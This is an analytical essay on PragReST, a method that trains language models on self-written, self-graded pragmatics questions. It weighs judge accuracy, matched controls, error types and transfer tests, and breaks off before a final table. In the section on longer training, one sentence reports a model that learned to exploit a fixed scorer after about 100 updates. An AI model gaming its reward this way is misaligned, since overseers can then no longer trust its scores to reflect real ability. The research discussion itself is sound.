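In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) divide the task among separate components. In one of their models, a speaker must describe one object so that a listener can pick it out from several. A language model proposes descriptions and judges which objects each one fits. An ordinary program then calculates what share of the other objects each description rules out. If no description rules out all of them, the language model adds detail to the best descriptions, for up to five rounds.

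This design lets researchers test each component separately. Across three studies, they found that language models were good at proposing alternatives, and better at evaluating them with intuitive judgements than with theoretical or formal measures. That gives some support to PragReST's use of ordinary language instead of numerical estimates. But in PragReST, the model proposes an alternative, evaluates it and draws a conclusion in a single trace, and the self-judge checks only the conclusion.

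## How can a model learn from itself what it often gets wrong?

In PragReST, the same model writes the practice questions, supplies the correct answers and marks its own work, even though it misreads speakers. If it misses a hint, it might write a question with the literal reading in the answer key, mark that reading as correct, and learn to repeat the mistake. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* also points out that this kind of training can't create information the model doesn't already have.

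However, the model is often right. Qwen3-14B answered 82.7% of LUDWIG's questions correctly before training. PragReST tries to build on that by giving the model tasks that should be easier than interpreting a speaker without help.

### Easier jobs for the same model

Writing a scene around a chosen meaning should be easier than working out a hidden meaning. Park and colleagues compare writing the scene to writing a question when you already know the answer.

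PragReST's prompt does not guarantee this advantage, because it specifies no meaning and asks for the scene before the answer. The model may choose a meaning while reasoning before it writes the scene, but if it doesn't, it has to interpret its own scene like any other reader. A writer can also fail to convey the intended meaning, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the DRInQ tests.

Grading is easier because the judge has a reference answer and only has to recognise that "She should get the iron out" means the same as "He wants Jane to iron the shirt". *Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, and finds that it largely determines how much a model can improve itself.

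*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models grade answers to maths, logic and general reasoning questions when they can see a reference answer. Qwen3-8B was right 94.0% of the time on a set in which half the answers were correct. On a harder set, where five strong models had split three to two, it was right 70.9% of the time. Rejecting every answer would have given the same score, because 709 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. A reference answer helps a lot in clear cases but much less in disputed ones, which are probably more common when the question is what a speaker meant.

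The script gives the model a third advantage, which is some outside help from people in the form of a theory of how to interpret speakers. If the model interprets better with the script than without it, training on its scripted answers can teach it something that training on its ordinary answers could not.

### Earlier self-training had answers to check

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for many questions and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it try again to explain how to get there. On a test of common sense, the trained model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The questions and correct answers still came from people.

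Later methods removed more of the human input. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) sampled several answers to each question and relied on their agreement instead of an answer key. In Self-Instruct, a model wrote new tasks as well as responses to them, and in work on self-rewarding models, it also scored its responses. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues had a model write its own maths questions and treated its most common answer to each as correct. They report that training on these questions and answers improved the model's mathematical reasoning without any outside supervision.

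Most of these successes were in areas where a program can check answers or at least compare them exactly, such as mathematics and code. Comparison is useful in mathematics partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors in reinforcement learning, describe a maths experiment that rewarded answers for matching the most common one. At the start of training, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the most common answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so rightly got no reward.

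Agreement among a model's own answers is weaker evidence of correctness in pragmatics than in mathematics, because misreadings of a speaker vary less than mathematical errors. A model that takes "I wore gloves" literally may do so nearly every time, and all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are identical. PragReST uses a separate judging step instead of relying on agreement, but the judge is a copy of the same model.

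### How often is the self-judge wrong?

Park and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 100 answers. Two of them labelled each answer independently, then discussed disagreements. They counted an answer as incorrect if either chose to skip it. At the cut-off used in training, the judge agreed with the human labels 80.0% of the time. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that people considered correct, was 0.780. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted, was 0.812. These figures imply the following counts.

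| | Correct by human label | Incorrect by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 39 | 11 |
| Judge rejected | 9 | 41 |

About a fifth of the accepted answers (11 of 50) were wrong by the human labels. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. Some of the 11 may have been ambiguous rather than wrong, since skipped answers counted as incorrect.

Raising the required margin from 0.8 to 0.99 hardly helped. The judge then accepted 43 answers, of which 10 were still wrong. At 0.8, it had already been almost certain about nearly all the answers it wrongly accepted, so its confidence could not be used to filter them out.

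At the same error rate, about 620 of the 2,816 answers accepted for supervised fine-tuning would be wrong. But those answers were probably better than the ones in the check. The judge accepted 94% of the scripted answers, assuming the model wrote one per question. It could not have accepted that many if it had rejected 19% of correct answers, as it did in the check. Also, about half the answers in the check were incorrect by the human labels, which is unlikely to be true of the scripted answers.

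The check also doesn't measure how often the reference answer misreads the speaker. The model wrote that reference, and the human reviewers, like the judge, saw it and assessed the new answer partly against it. Their labels therefore measure how well the judge compares answers.

### What wrong grades teach

If the judge's errors were random, the model could still learn from its grades. Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for how much of the learning signal remains:

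J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

In the human check, the judge accepted 11 of 52 wrong answers and rejected 9 of 48 correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.21 − 0.19, or 0.60. If these errors were random, correct answers would still get higher rewards on average, and training would mostly be slower. The final result could also be worse in a short run with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like PragReST's.

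Errors that reflect the model's own misunderstandings are more harmful. In the DRInQ tests, a model took an older sibling's confident offer to carry some shopping as an insult. Suppose a model with this weakness writes a similar scene, with "The speaker thinks the listener is weak" as the reference answer. The judge, which shares the weakness, accepts the question. Training then gives the reward for correctness to answers that describe an insult instead of those that correctly describe an offer of help, so each further round makes the misreading more likely.

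A blind spot can also leave gaps in the training data. A model that does not know about a certain kind of hint is unlikely to write questions about it, so it gets no practice at interpreting it.

Gupta and Joshi report a maths experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as references. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues that the survey also covers, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. PragReST's judge, at 80.0%, would fall in the harmful range, but PragReST's models still improved on human-written tests. These thresholds therefore do not transfer directly, perhaps because the judge is more accurate on typical training answers than on the sample.

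Wrong conclusions may do less harm during supervised fine-tuning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that models first trained on incorrect solutions with good reasoning habits did about as well as those trained on correct ones. So a trace that compares alternatives sensibly but reaches the wrong answer could still teach a model to compare them. The finding is less reassuring when the comparison itself is faulty, for example when a model interprets every offer as an insult.

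Longer training increases the risk. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. These rewards strengthened the model's initial preferences, which helped when it tended to be confident about correct answers but failed badly otherwise. Performance rose and then fell with every method tested. PragReST differs somewhat because its references and judge are fixed, but a fixed judge is not a complete safeguard. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to exploit a fixed scorer after about 100 updates, slightly more than PragReST's maximum of about 90.

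Limited human checking could help. In one experiment in the survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse in performance when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. For PragReST, the judge's confidence would be a poor guide to which items people should check, because the judge was so confident in its mistakes.

### New ability or greater reliability?

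When self-training raises a model's score, the model may just be giving correct answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, without having learned to understand anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in mathematics, code and visual reasoning by letting models try each problem many times. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

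Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made models more likely to find solutions that the base models could already produce. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did add new solutions.

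In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve even when its rewards contain no information about correctness. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, amplified the model's existing and useful habit of reasoning by writing code. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead suggests that this training makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can help even where memorisation isn't involved.

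Replies to Yue and colleagues give mixed evidence. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models on tasks that require several steps of tool use. On a simulated shopping task, training one Gemma model raised the share of problems it solved in all 128 tries from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two tries than the original model with sixteen. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a trained model solved some mazes of a type that the original never solved in up to 512 tries. Training can therefore add new abilities, but this may be rare. In each of the six comparisons in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes.

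The length and order of training may explain some of the disagreement. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training first makes a model produce its most likely solutions more often, and that the model finds rarer ones only if training continues long enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning increased the number of problems solved within 32 tries when it started directly from a pretrained model. When supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, fine-tuning produced the increase, and reinforcement learning then slightly reduced it.

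PragReST's reinforcement learning is short, follows fine-tuning on the same questions, and penalises large changes, which suggests that this stage mainly makes the model more reliable. If PragReST adds any new ability, it more likely comes from fine-tuning on the scripted answers. Greater reliability would still be valuable, because someone talking to a chatbot usually gets one reply and has no answer key for choosing the best of 128 replies.

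### Telling them apart in pragmatics

Park and colleagues report results from repeated sampling for mathematics but not for pragmatics, where they score one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. To find out what training changed, researchers could sample many answers to each question before and after it, and calculate the three measures that Oh and colleagues use:

- Accuracy is the share of all sampled answers that are correct.
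- Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct answer, the same measure as pass@k.
- Consistency is the share of questions for which every answer is correct.

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions, with eight sampled answers per question. The first model gets every question right four times out of eight. The second gets five questions right every time and the other five wrong every time. After training, both models get seven questions right every time and the other three wrong every time.

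| | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model before training | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Second model before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Either model after training | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Accuracy rises by 20 points in both cases. But the first model has become more consistent and can no longer answer three questions that it sometimes got right before, while the second can now answer two that it never got right.

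This comparison needs open-ended answers. Random guessing produces at least one correct answer in eight tries 99.6% of the time on a yes-or-no test such as LUDWIG, and 83% of the time on a test with five options. People would also have to grade at least some of the answers, because the self-judge might accept the same misreadings before and after training.

Even a model that fails every time may only need a better prompt. GPT-4, for example, interpreted the answer about the bus, "You can't rely on it", correctly only after seeing examples of written reasoning. Researchers should therefore also test the untrained model with PragReST's script in the prompt. If the untrained model's coverage then matches the trained model's, training has probably taught the model to do unprompted what it could already do with instructions.

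A version of PragReST trained with random rewards would help show whether the judge's grades matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such training to estimate how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness. If random rewards raised pragmatic scores as much as the self-judge's rewards, the gain from reinforcement learning could not have come from the judge's ability to recognise a good interpretation.

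## Does counterfactual reasoning add anything beyond more training on the same data?

PragReST raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on three pragmatics tests from 78.7% to 84.2%. The matched control went through the same pipeline without the counterfactual script, which instructs the model to consider what the speaker could have said instead. It reached 81.7%, so 3.0 of the 5.5 points came without that instruction. The remaining 2.5 points are the main evidence that counterfactual reasoning adds something, but they amount to 34 questions out of 1,226, few enough that chance could explain them.

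### Gains over the original models

Park and colleagues used LUDWIG for indirect answers, MetoQA for metonymy, AltPrag for explaining replies, and PragMega for seven pragmatic phenomena. PragMega comes from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023). The first three columns of figures below are percentages of correct answers, the fourth is their average, and AltPrag scores are out of 10.

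| Model | PragMega | LUDWIG | MetoQA | Average | AltPrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 73.4 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 7.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, PragReST | 80.5 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 78.7 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, PragReST | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 8.14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, original | 71.6 | 82.3 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 7.39 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, PragReST | 78.1 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 7.72 |
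| gpt-oss-20b, original | 68.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 7.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, PragReST | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 7.47 |

Every score rose, and the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher average score than the original 14-billion-parameter one. The Hugging Face page for the larger trained model, *Qwen3-14B-PragReST*, gives the same scores as the paper. For the smaller trained model, Hugging Face lists 79.3% on PragMega, 83.3% on LUDWIG and 80.7% on MetoQA, which differ from the paper's figures but have the same average.

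The method also improved Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it is not specific to Qwen. Park and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for gpt-oss-20b and kept its reasoning effort low, yet it had the largest average gain, 6.7 points. They report no matched control for either model, so these gains could come from the script or from the rest of the pipeline.

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B three separate times. Its average over the three accuracy tests was 83.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 83.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The control is also fine-tuned, so the size of this gain doesn't show that comparing alternatives caused it.

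### Other ways of training for pragmatics

Park and colleagues also compared PragReST with two earlier training methods that rely on outside supervision. The first, from Wu and colleagues, is a form of preference tuning that changes only some of a model's layers. In this comparison, it used human-labelled questions about social situations. The second, from Sravanthi and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests.

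| Training | 8B, PragMega | 8B, LUDWIG | 14B, PragMega | 14B, LUDWIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Preference tuning | 67.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations | 69.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| PragReST | 80.5 | 83.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

Both methods lowered PragMega scores at both model sizes. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on explanations brought it within one question of PragReST on LUDWIG, but the explanation data include reworked LUDWIG questions.

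PragReST is clearly the better method for these particular models, but this is only weak evidence that counterfactual reasoning helps, because the methods also differ in their questions, source of explanations and type of training. The earlier methods may also help newer models less. Sravanthi and colleagues got their large gains with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B may already be able to work out most of what is in GPT-4o mini's explanations.

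### What the control leaves unexplained

The matched control removes most of those differences, because only the instruction for answering the practice questions changes.

The percentages for Qwen3-14B correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on tests of 169, 600 and 457 questions.

| Test | Questions | Original | Control | PragReST | PragReST's lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
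| PragMega | 169 | 138 | 143 | 145 | 2 |
| LUDWIG | 600 | 496 | 506 | 519 | 13 |
| MetoQA | 457 | 328 | 348 | 367 | 19 |
| Total | 1,226 | 962 | 997 | 1,031 | 34 |

PragReST answered 69 more questions correctly than the original model. The control accounts for 35 of these, so the counterfactual script accounts for at most the other 34.

A different set of questions would have produced a somewhat different lead. The standard error estimates how much the lead would typically vary from one set to another. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, we can calculate it in three steps:

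1. For a model with accuracy p on a test of n questions, the variance of the number of correct answers is n × p × (1 − p).
2. Adding these variances for both models on all three tests gives about 347.
3. The square root of 347 is 18.6, which is the standard error in questions.

PragReST's lead of 34 correct answers over the control is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the 2 that researchers usually look for. The 95% range runs from about 3 fewer correct answers than the control to 71 more. PragReST's lead of 69 over the original model is 3.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The control's lead over the original is also about 1.8 standard errors. We can be confident that the full pipeline helped this model on these tests, but much less confident about how much of the gain came from counterfactual reasoning and how much from additional training.

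This calculation is probably too pessimistic about the script. Both models started from the same weights, learned from similar material and answered the same questions, so many of the same questions were probably hard for both. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the questions that exactly one model got right. If there were 100 of these, PragReST would have answered 67 correctly and the control 33, a lead of 3.4 standard errors. If there were 300, the split would be 167 to 133, a lead of only 2.0 standard errors. Running this test requires both models' answers to each question, not just their overall scores.

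### Where the lead comes from

More than half of the lead comes from MetoQA. One of its questions is what "blue jacket" refers to in the sentence "She is attracted to blue jacket". The options are a colour, a jacket, a sailor and the sea, and the correct answer is the sailor. Answering correctly mainly requires having learned that "bluejacket" is a word for a sailor. Reasoning about why the speaker did not just say "sailor" wouldn't help a model that had never been trained on the expression.

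PragMega seems a better test of whether counterfactual reasoning helps. When Paul tells Jane that his blue shirt is creased, for example, it makes sense to ask what he would have said if he had only wanted to complain. PragReST got only two more of the 169 items right than the control. The test is too small to rule out a real advantage of several points, but the results do not show that the script helps most on items where such a question seems most useful.

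A model could also score higher on MetoQA simply by avoiding literal options more often, without getting better at working out what speakers mean. MetoQA's questions are about metonymy, so an option that takes the words at face value will rarely be correct. The counterfactual script could encourage this habit, since it includes instructions not to rely on literal meaning alone and to come up with a more literal alternative to set aside. LUDWIG is less vulnerable to this shortcut because the right answer may be "yes" or "no", and PragReST led there by 13 questions in its main run.

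### One run of the control

Training the same model again gives slightly different results, because the model writes different responses each time. Park and colleagues report three runs of PragReST on Qwen3-14B but only one of the control. This table compares the average of the three runs with the control.

| | PragMega | LUDWIG | MetoQA | Average | AltPrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, one run | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 81.7 | 8.07 |
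| PragReST, main run | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 8.14 |
| PragReST, mean of three runs | 86.0 | 85.1 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 8.00 |

The average of three runs is a better estimate of what the method usually achieves. With that average, the lead over the control falls from 2.5 points to 1.9, or from 34 questions to about 23. On LUDWIG the lead falls from 13 questions to about 4, and MetoQA accounts for about 17 of the 23. On AltPrag, PragReST's average is slightly below the control's score.

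The control was run only once, so its score could also be high or low by chance. PragReST's LUDWIG score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, or about 8 questions, while its PragMega score barely changed. If the control varied by similar amounts, and its scores on the three tests varied independently, a single run's average across the tests would typically be within about 0.6 points of its long-run value. A difference of 1.9 points would then be hard to explain by variation between training runs alone. However, three runs give only a rough idea of that variation, and the uncertainty from the limited number of questions remains. Two more runs of the control would help a lot and take little extra work.

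### The case for the script

Park and colleagues conclude that counterfactual reasoning is "the critical ingredient", rather than extra data, exposure to the task or reinforcement learning. The main run gives this some support, because PragReST beat the control on all four tests, which required quite different answers: a choice between several interpretations, a "yes" or "no", the object of a reference, and an explanation in the model's own words. If the two methods were equally good and the tests were independent, PragReST would win all four only one time in 16. But the tests aren't fully independent, because they all compared the same two trained models, and a lucky training run could raise several scores.

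The other evidence comes from direct comparisons on AltPrag. In one of its conversations, a teacher tells Sam that he has too much on his plate. Sam could thank the teacher for the concern and say he can manage, or say that he likes it that way. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of explanations of such replies without telling it which model wrote each one. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred PragReST's explanations to the original model's 67.4% of the time, and to those from PragReST before reinforcement learning 53.9% of the time. It also preferred them to explanations from the two earlier training methods and the control.

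These preferences are some evidence, because a model can't produce a good explanation by guessing or by avoiding the literal option. But AltPrag asks the model to compare two things a speaker could have said, which is close to what the counterfactual script trains it to do. An advantage here could mean that the model understands speakers better, or that it has learned to write the kind of explanation the test asks for. The control scored 8.07 and PragReST averaged 8.00 over three runs, which suggests that any advantage is small. It would help to have people as well as GPT-4.1 compare PragReST's explanations with the control's.

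Park and colleagues also examined reasoning traces and found that errors tended to fall most in the categories where the model's use of counterfactual reasoning had increased most. This fits their explanation, but the correlation comes from comparing PragReST with the original model, so it can't separate the script's contribution from everything else the training changed.

### How well matched were the instructions?

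A control can isolate the effect of comparing an utterance with alternatives only if its other instructions are as good as those in the counterfactual prompt. The short control prompt described earlier asks only for a final answer. A longer version, with at least seven numbered principles, tells the model to state what the utterance literally says, identify the relevant clues in the context, and explain how they affect the meaning. It then asks for "a concise reasoning trace followed by the final answer".

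Besides the comparison, even this longer prompt differs from the counterfactual script in asking for concise reasoning, so PragReST may have learned from longer traces. This could matter because longer traces contain more text to learn from, even when the number of questions is the same. The model also learns from the traces how long to think, and Kou and colleagues found that the length of thinking can change how a model reads "some".

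The control prompt is also more cautious than the script. It has warnings against unsupported assumptions and over-interpretation, along with instructions to prefer readings that the scene directly supports and not to choose an answer merely because it is possible. The script has only one such warning. The extra caution could lower the control's scores on tests where most correct answers go beyond the literal words, but it might help on tests that include plain remarks.

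Another version of the paper's results gives lower scores for the control. There, the Qwen3-14B control scored 78.7% on PragMega and 82.8% on LUDWIG, so PragReST leads by 12 and 22 questions instead of 2 and 13. The Qwen3-8B control averaged 74.6% over the three accuracy tests, about a point below the original model, and PragReST beat the control by 69 questions, or about 3.4 standard errors. On these figures, training without the script did not improve the smaller model, and the case for counterfactual reasoning looks strong.

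The two sets of scores might reflect the two versions of the control prompt. If so, better general advice about context alone closed much of the gap, and the apparent value of counterfactual reasoning depends heavily on the control it is compared with. The higher-scoring control is the better guide to what the script itself contributes because it is the more demanding comparison. But the lower scores still matter because they include the only complete set of control results for Qwen3-8B. The script could plausibly help a weaker model more, since a stronger one may already consider alternatives without being told to.

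A cleaner control would keep the counterfactual script and remove only the request for an alternative utterance and the sentence pattern that begins "If the speaker had intended X". Its traces would need to be about as long as PragReST's. Sato and colleagues' invented theory of meaning suggests another control, in which the model compares what the speaker said with an irrelevant alternative. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from the form of the reasoning rather than from comparing relevant alternatives.

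### Would more ordinary data do the same?

In these experiments, the control never gets more data than PragReST. They compare two kinds of trace for roughly the same number of questions, so they cannot show how much additional ordinary training the control would need to match the script.

That experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the model writes its own questions and nobody has to label them. Researchers could train the control on 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 questions and see how its scores change. If it reached 84.2% with 6,000, the counterfactual script would help about as much as doubling the data. The script would still be useful for making training more efficient, but it wouldn't teach anything that ordinary practice can't. If the control's scores levelled off below PragReST's, that would be much better evidence that comparing alternatives adds something that more training on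 the same data doesn't.

Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning and preference training improve pragmatic ability without any counterfactual script, so more ordinary data could plausibly help further. But extra questions from the same model may soon become repetitive, and they will contain the same misunderstandings as the model's earlier ones. PragReST's data could have the same problems, so a fair experiment would increase the data for both methods and compare how performance changes.

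### Scores close to people's

Qwen3-14B with PragReST scored about as well as people on all three accuracy tests.

| Test | People (%) | PragReST (%) | Approximate difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 86.4 | 85.8 | 1 fewer |
| LUDWIG | 86.2 | 86.5 | 2 more |
| MetoQA | 80.0 | 80.3 | 1 more |

These differences are far too small to show that the model is better or worse than people. On short written items like these, it chooses the official answer about as often as the people in these studies did.

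The human score on MetoQA is less reliable than some of the others. It comes from three people who each answered the same 100 questions, while the model answered 457, and with so few questions it could easily be several points too high or too low. Sravanthi and colleagues, who created MetoQA, describe the three as fluent English speakers who had graduated from a technical university, and note that their answers are not an expert reference. Someone who understands speakers well may still get a question wrong because they don't know the word "bluejacket". People who knew more of these expressions would probably score well above 80%.

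Park and colleagues suggest that the gains on some tests may be modest partly because performance is already close to human level. This is reasonable if the remaining questions are mostly ambiguous or mislabelled. But the best person tested by Ruis and colleagues scored 92% on LUDWIG, which leaves more room for improvement than the gap between PragReST and its control. A person and a model with equal scores can also make different mistakes. The person may misread a question through inattention and later get a similar one right, while the model may fail every time on a particular kind of remark.

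Near-human scores are even weaker evidence of what caused the improvement. The control was only 3 questions behind people on PragMega and 11 behind on LUDWIG. The original Qwen3-14B was already within 5 points of people on both tests. Of the three tests, it was far behind only on MetoQA.

A model can also match people on LUDWIG and still have trouble when the situation changes what the same words mean, as the best models did on the hard DRInQ items from Arai and Ren.

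## Which errors remain, and does the improvement carry over to other tests?

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B together gave 76 wrong answers on PragMega before PragReST training and 57 after it. The trained models took remarks literally less often and missed fewer intentions, but they made at least as many inferences that the scene did not support. The gains are less certain outside the original tests. In an independent test, a trained model read "some" and "or" less literally, but training hardly improved the models' judgement of courtroom testimony.

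### Five kinds of mistake

Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the errors. It proposed recurring kinds of mistake from batches of wrong PragMega answers and merged them into five. It then gave each wrong answer every label that applied, based on both the answer and its reasoning trace.

| Kind of mistake | What the model does | Number before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intent | Fails to see what the speaker is trying to do, such as make a request or avoid a question | 40 to 22 |
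| Literal bias | Relies on the wording when the context calls for another reading | 30 to 15 |
| Figurative or humour error | Fails to connect a metaphor or joke with its intended meaning | 8 to 4 |
| Unsupported inference | Reads too much into weak clues or invents an assumption | No decrease |
| Misjudged link between events | Gets wrong whether one event in a story explains or leads to another | No decrease |

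A model that interprets Paul as just unhappy about his creased shirt has missed his intent. Reading "This town is a chimney" as a statement about an actual chimney shows literal bias and is also a failure to interpret a metaphor. An answer can have several error labels, so the counts overlap.

Three people, two from the project and one from outside it, checked the labels on 40 errors without knowing which model had made each error. They agreed with one another on 83.8% of the yes-or-no decisions about whether a label applied, and with GPT-4.1-mini on 82.6%. GPT-4.1-mini's labels are therefore about as reliable as a person's, although roughly one decision in six is open to dispute. The newer GPT-5.5 agreed with the three people on only 77.2% of decisions.

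Literal-bias labels halved while wrong answers overall fell by a quarter, which suggests that training helped most with the problem it was meant to fix. Figurative errors fell from 8 to 4, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

Some of the change could also come from how the trained models write. PragReST trains a model to contrast literal and intended meanings in its trace. If the model still answers wrongly, someone reading the trace may attribute the error to an unsupported inference instead of literal bias. Hiding the model's name does not prevent this, because the reader still sees the style of the trace.

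The analysis also leaves out the matched control, which trained without the counterfactual script. The two control models made 64 errors on PragMega, so ordinary pragmatic training reduced the total by 12, compared with 19 for PragReST. The control was also instructed not to rely on literal meaning alone, so it may have reduced the same kinds of mistake. Labelling those 64 errors would take little work and would show whether it did.

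### Scoring the reasoning

Park and colleagues link the improvement to counterfactual reasoning by scoring the traces. A GPT-based evaluator gives a trace one point for each of five features:

- It says what the speaker would have said or done if they had meant something else.
- It names another utterance or action that would fit a different meaning.
- It points out a mismatch between the surface reading and the context.
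- It discusses the speaker's intention or goal.
- It contrasts the literal meaning with the intended one.

The kinds of error that fell most were generally those whose average score rose most. We would expect this if comparing alternatives prevented those errors, but the score is too broad to show that it did. Suppose a model writes in its trace that Paul's words literally describe a shirt, but that he is late and probably wants Jane to iron it. The trace could get three points without mentioning anything else Paul might have said. The control's instructions also encourage a model to discuss intentions and contrast literal with implied meaning, so the control's score could have risen too.

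The score and the error labels also come from the same traces. A trace that contrasts literal and intended meaning gets a higher score and is less likely to be labeled literal, so the two measures would tend to be correlated even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. With only five kinds of error, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

A more direct test would be to edit a trained model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Researchers could remove the comparison, or replace the alternative with an irrelevant one, and have the model answer from the edited text.

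### An independent test with "some" and "or"

In October 2026, four months after PragReST appeared, Kou and colleagues included the 8-billion-parameter version in their tests of how models interpret "some" and "or". Their tests are a useful check on whether the training carries over, because none of the four tests in the original evaluation concentrates on these words. The table shows how often each model chose the implied meaning and its accuracy on indirect answers from LUDWIG.

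| Model and setting | "Some" (%) | "Or" (%) | Indirect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 29.5 | 37.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.0 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking that opens with a sentence about intent | 12.8 | 15.2 | 78.2 |
| PragReST, thinking | 19.2 | 21.2 | 82.1 |

With thinking on, the original model almost never inferred "not all" or "not both". PragReST restored more than half of the implied readings that thinking had removed, and accuracy on indirect answers stayed about the same. But PragReST still answered literally about four times in five, and it inferred "not all" less often than the original model did without thinking.

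The test is also small. PragReST chose the implied meaning for about 5 of 26 items with "some" and 7 of 33 with "or". That is two more items for each word than the untrained model managed with one added sentence about intent. However, training kept accuracy on indirect answers higher than the added sentence did, by about four items out of 95.

On indirect answers, the trained model was 1.4 points behind here, whereas Park and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points on all 600 LUDWIG items. This test had only 95 items, so the difference amounts to one or two answers and neither contradicts nor confirms the original gain.

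The two evaluations also generated answers differently. Park and colleagues always took the most probable next token, whereas Kou and colleagues sampled three answers to each question with some randomness. Such details can affect scores more than the training does. In Kou and colleagues' main experiment, the untrained model with thinking scored 75.3% on indirect answers, 8 points below its score in this comparison.

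At least two things other than a better understanding of speakers could explain the extra "not all" readings. The length limit in PragReST's training may have made the model stop reasoning before it reaches the literal reading, or the model may have become more likely to answer "yes".

Researchers could test both explanations by measuring the length of the traces and rewording the questions so that "no" is the pragmatic answer. Running the matched control on the same items would then show whether the counterfactual script was responsible.

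### Speakers who are not cooperating

PragReST's script has the model assume that a speaker is trying to give relevant information, but a witness under cross-examination may be trying to give away as little as possible. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) tested whether models can tell when an answer helps or harms the witness's side. It used transcripts from three American criminal trials, including those of O. J. Simpson and the leaders of the energy company Enron.

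For about 800 exchanges, annotators recorded whether each answer committed the witness to something helpful or harmful, whether it broke any of Grice's maxims, and whether it contradicted earlier testimony. Zheng and colleagues used these labels to score each answer's benefits and drawbacks and to keep a running balance of the two. To test a model, they have it label the same exchanges and correlate its scores with the annotators', where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

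Park and colleagues ran this test on the Qwen3 models before and after PragReST training. The table compares the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with the average for the models Zheng and colleagues tested and with the agreement between people.

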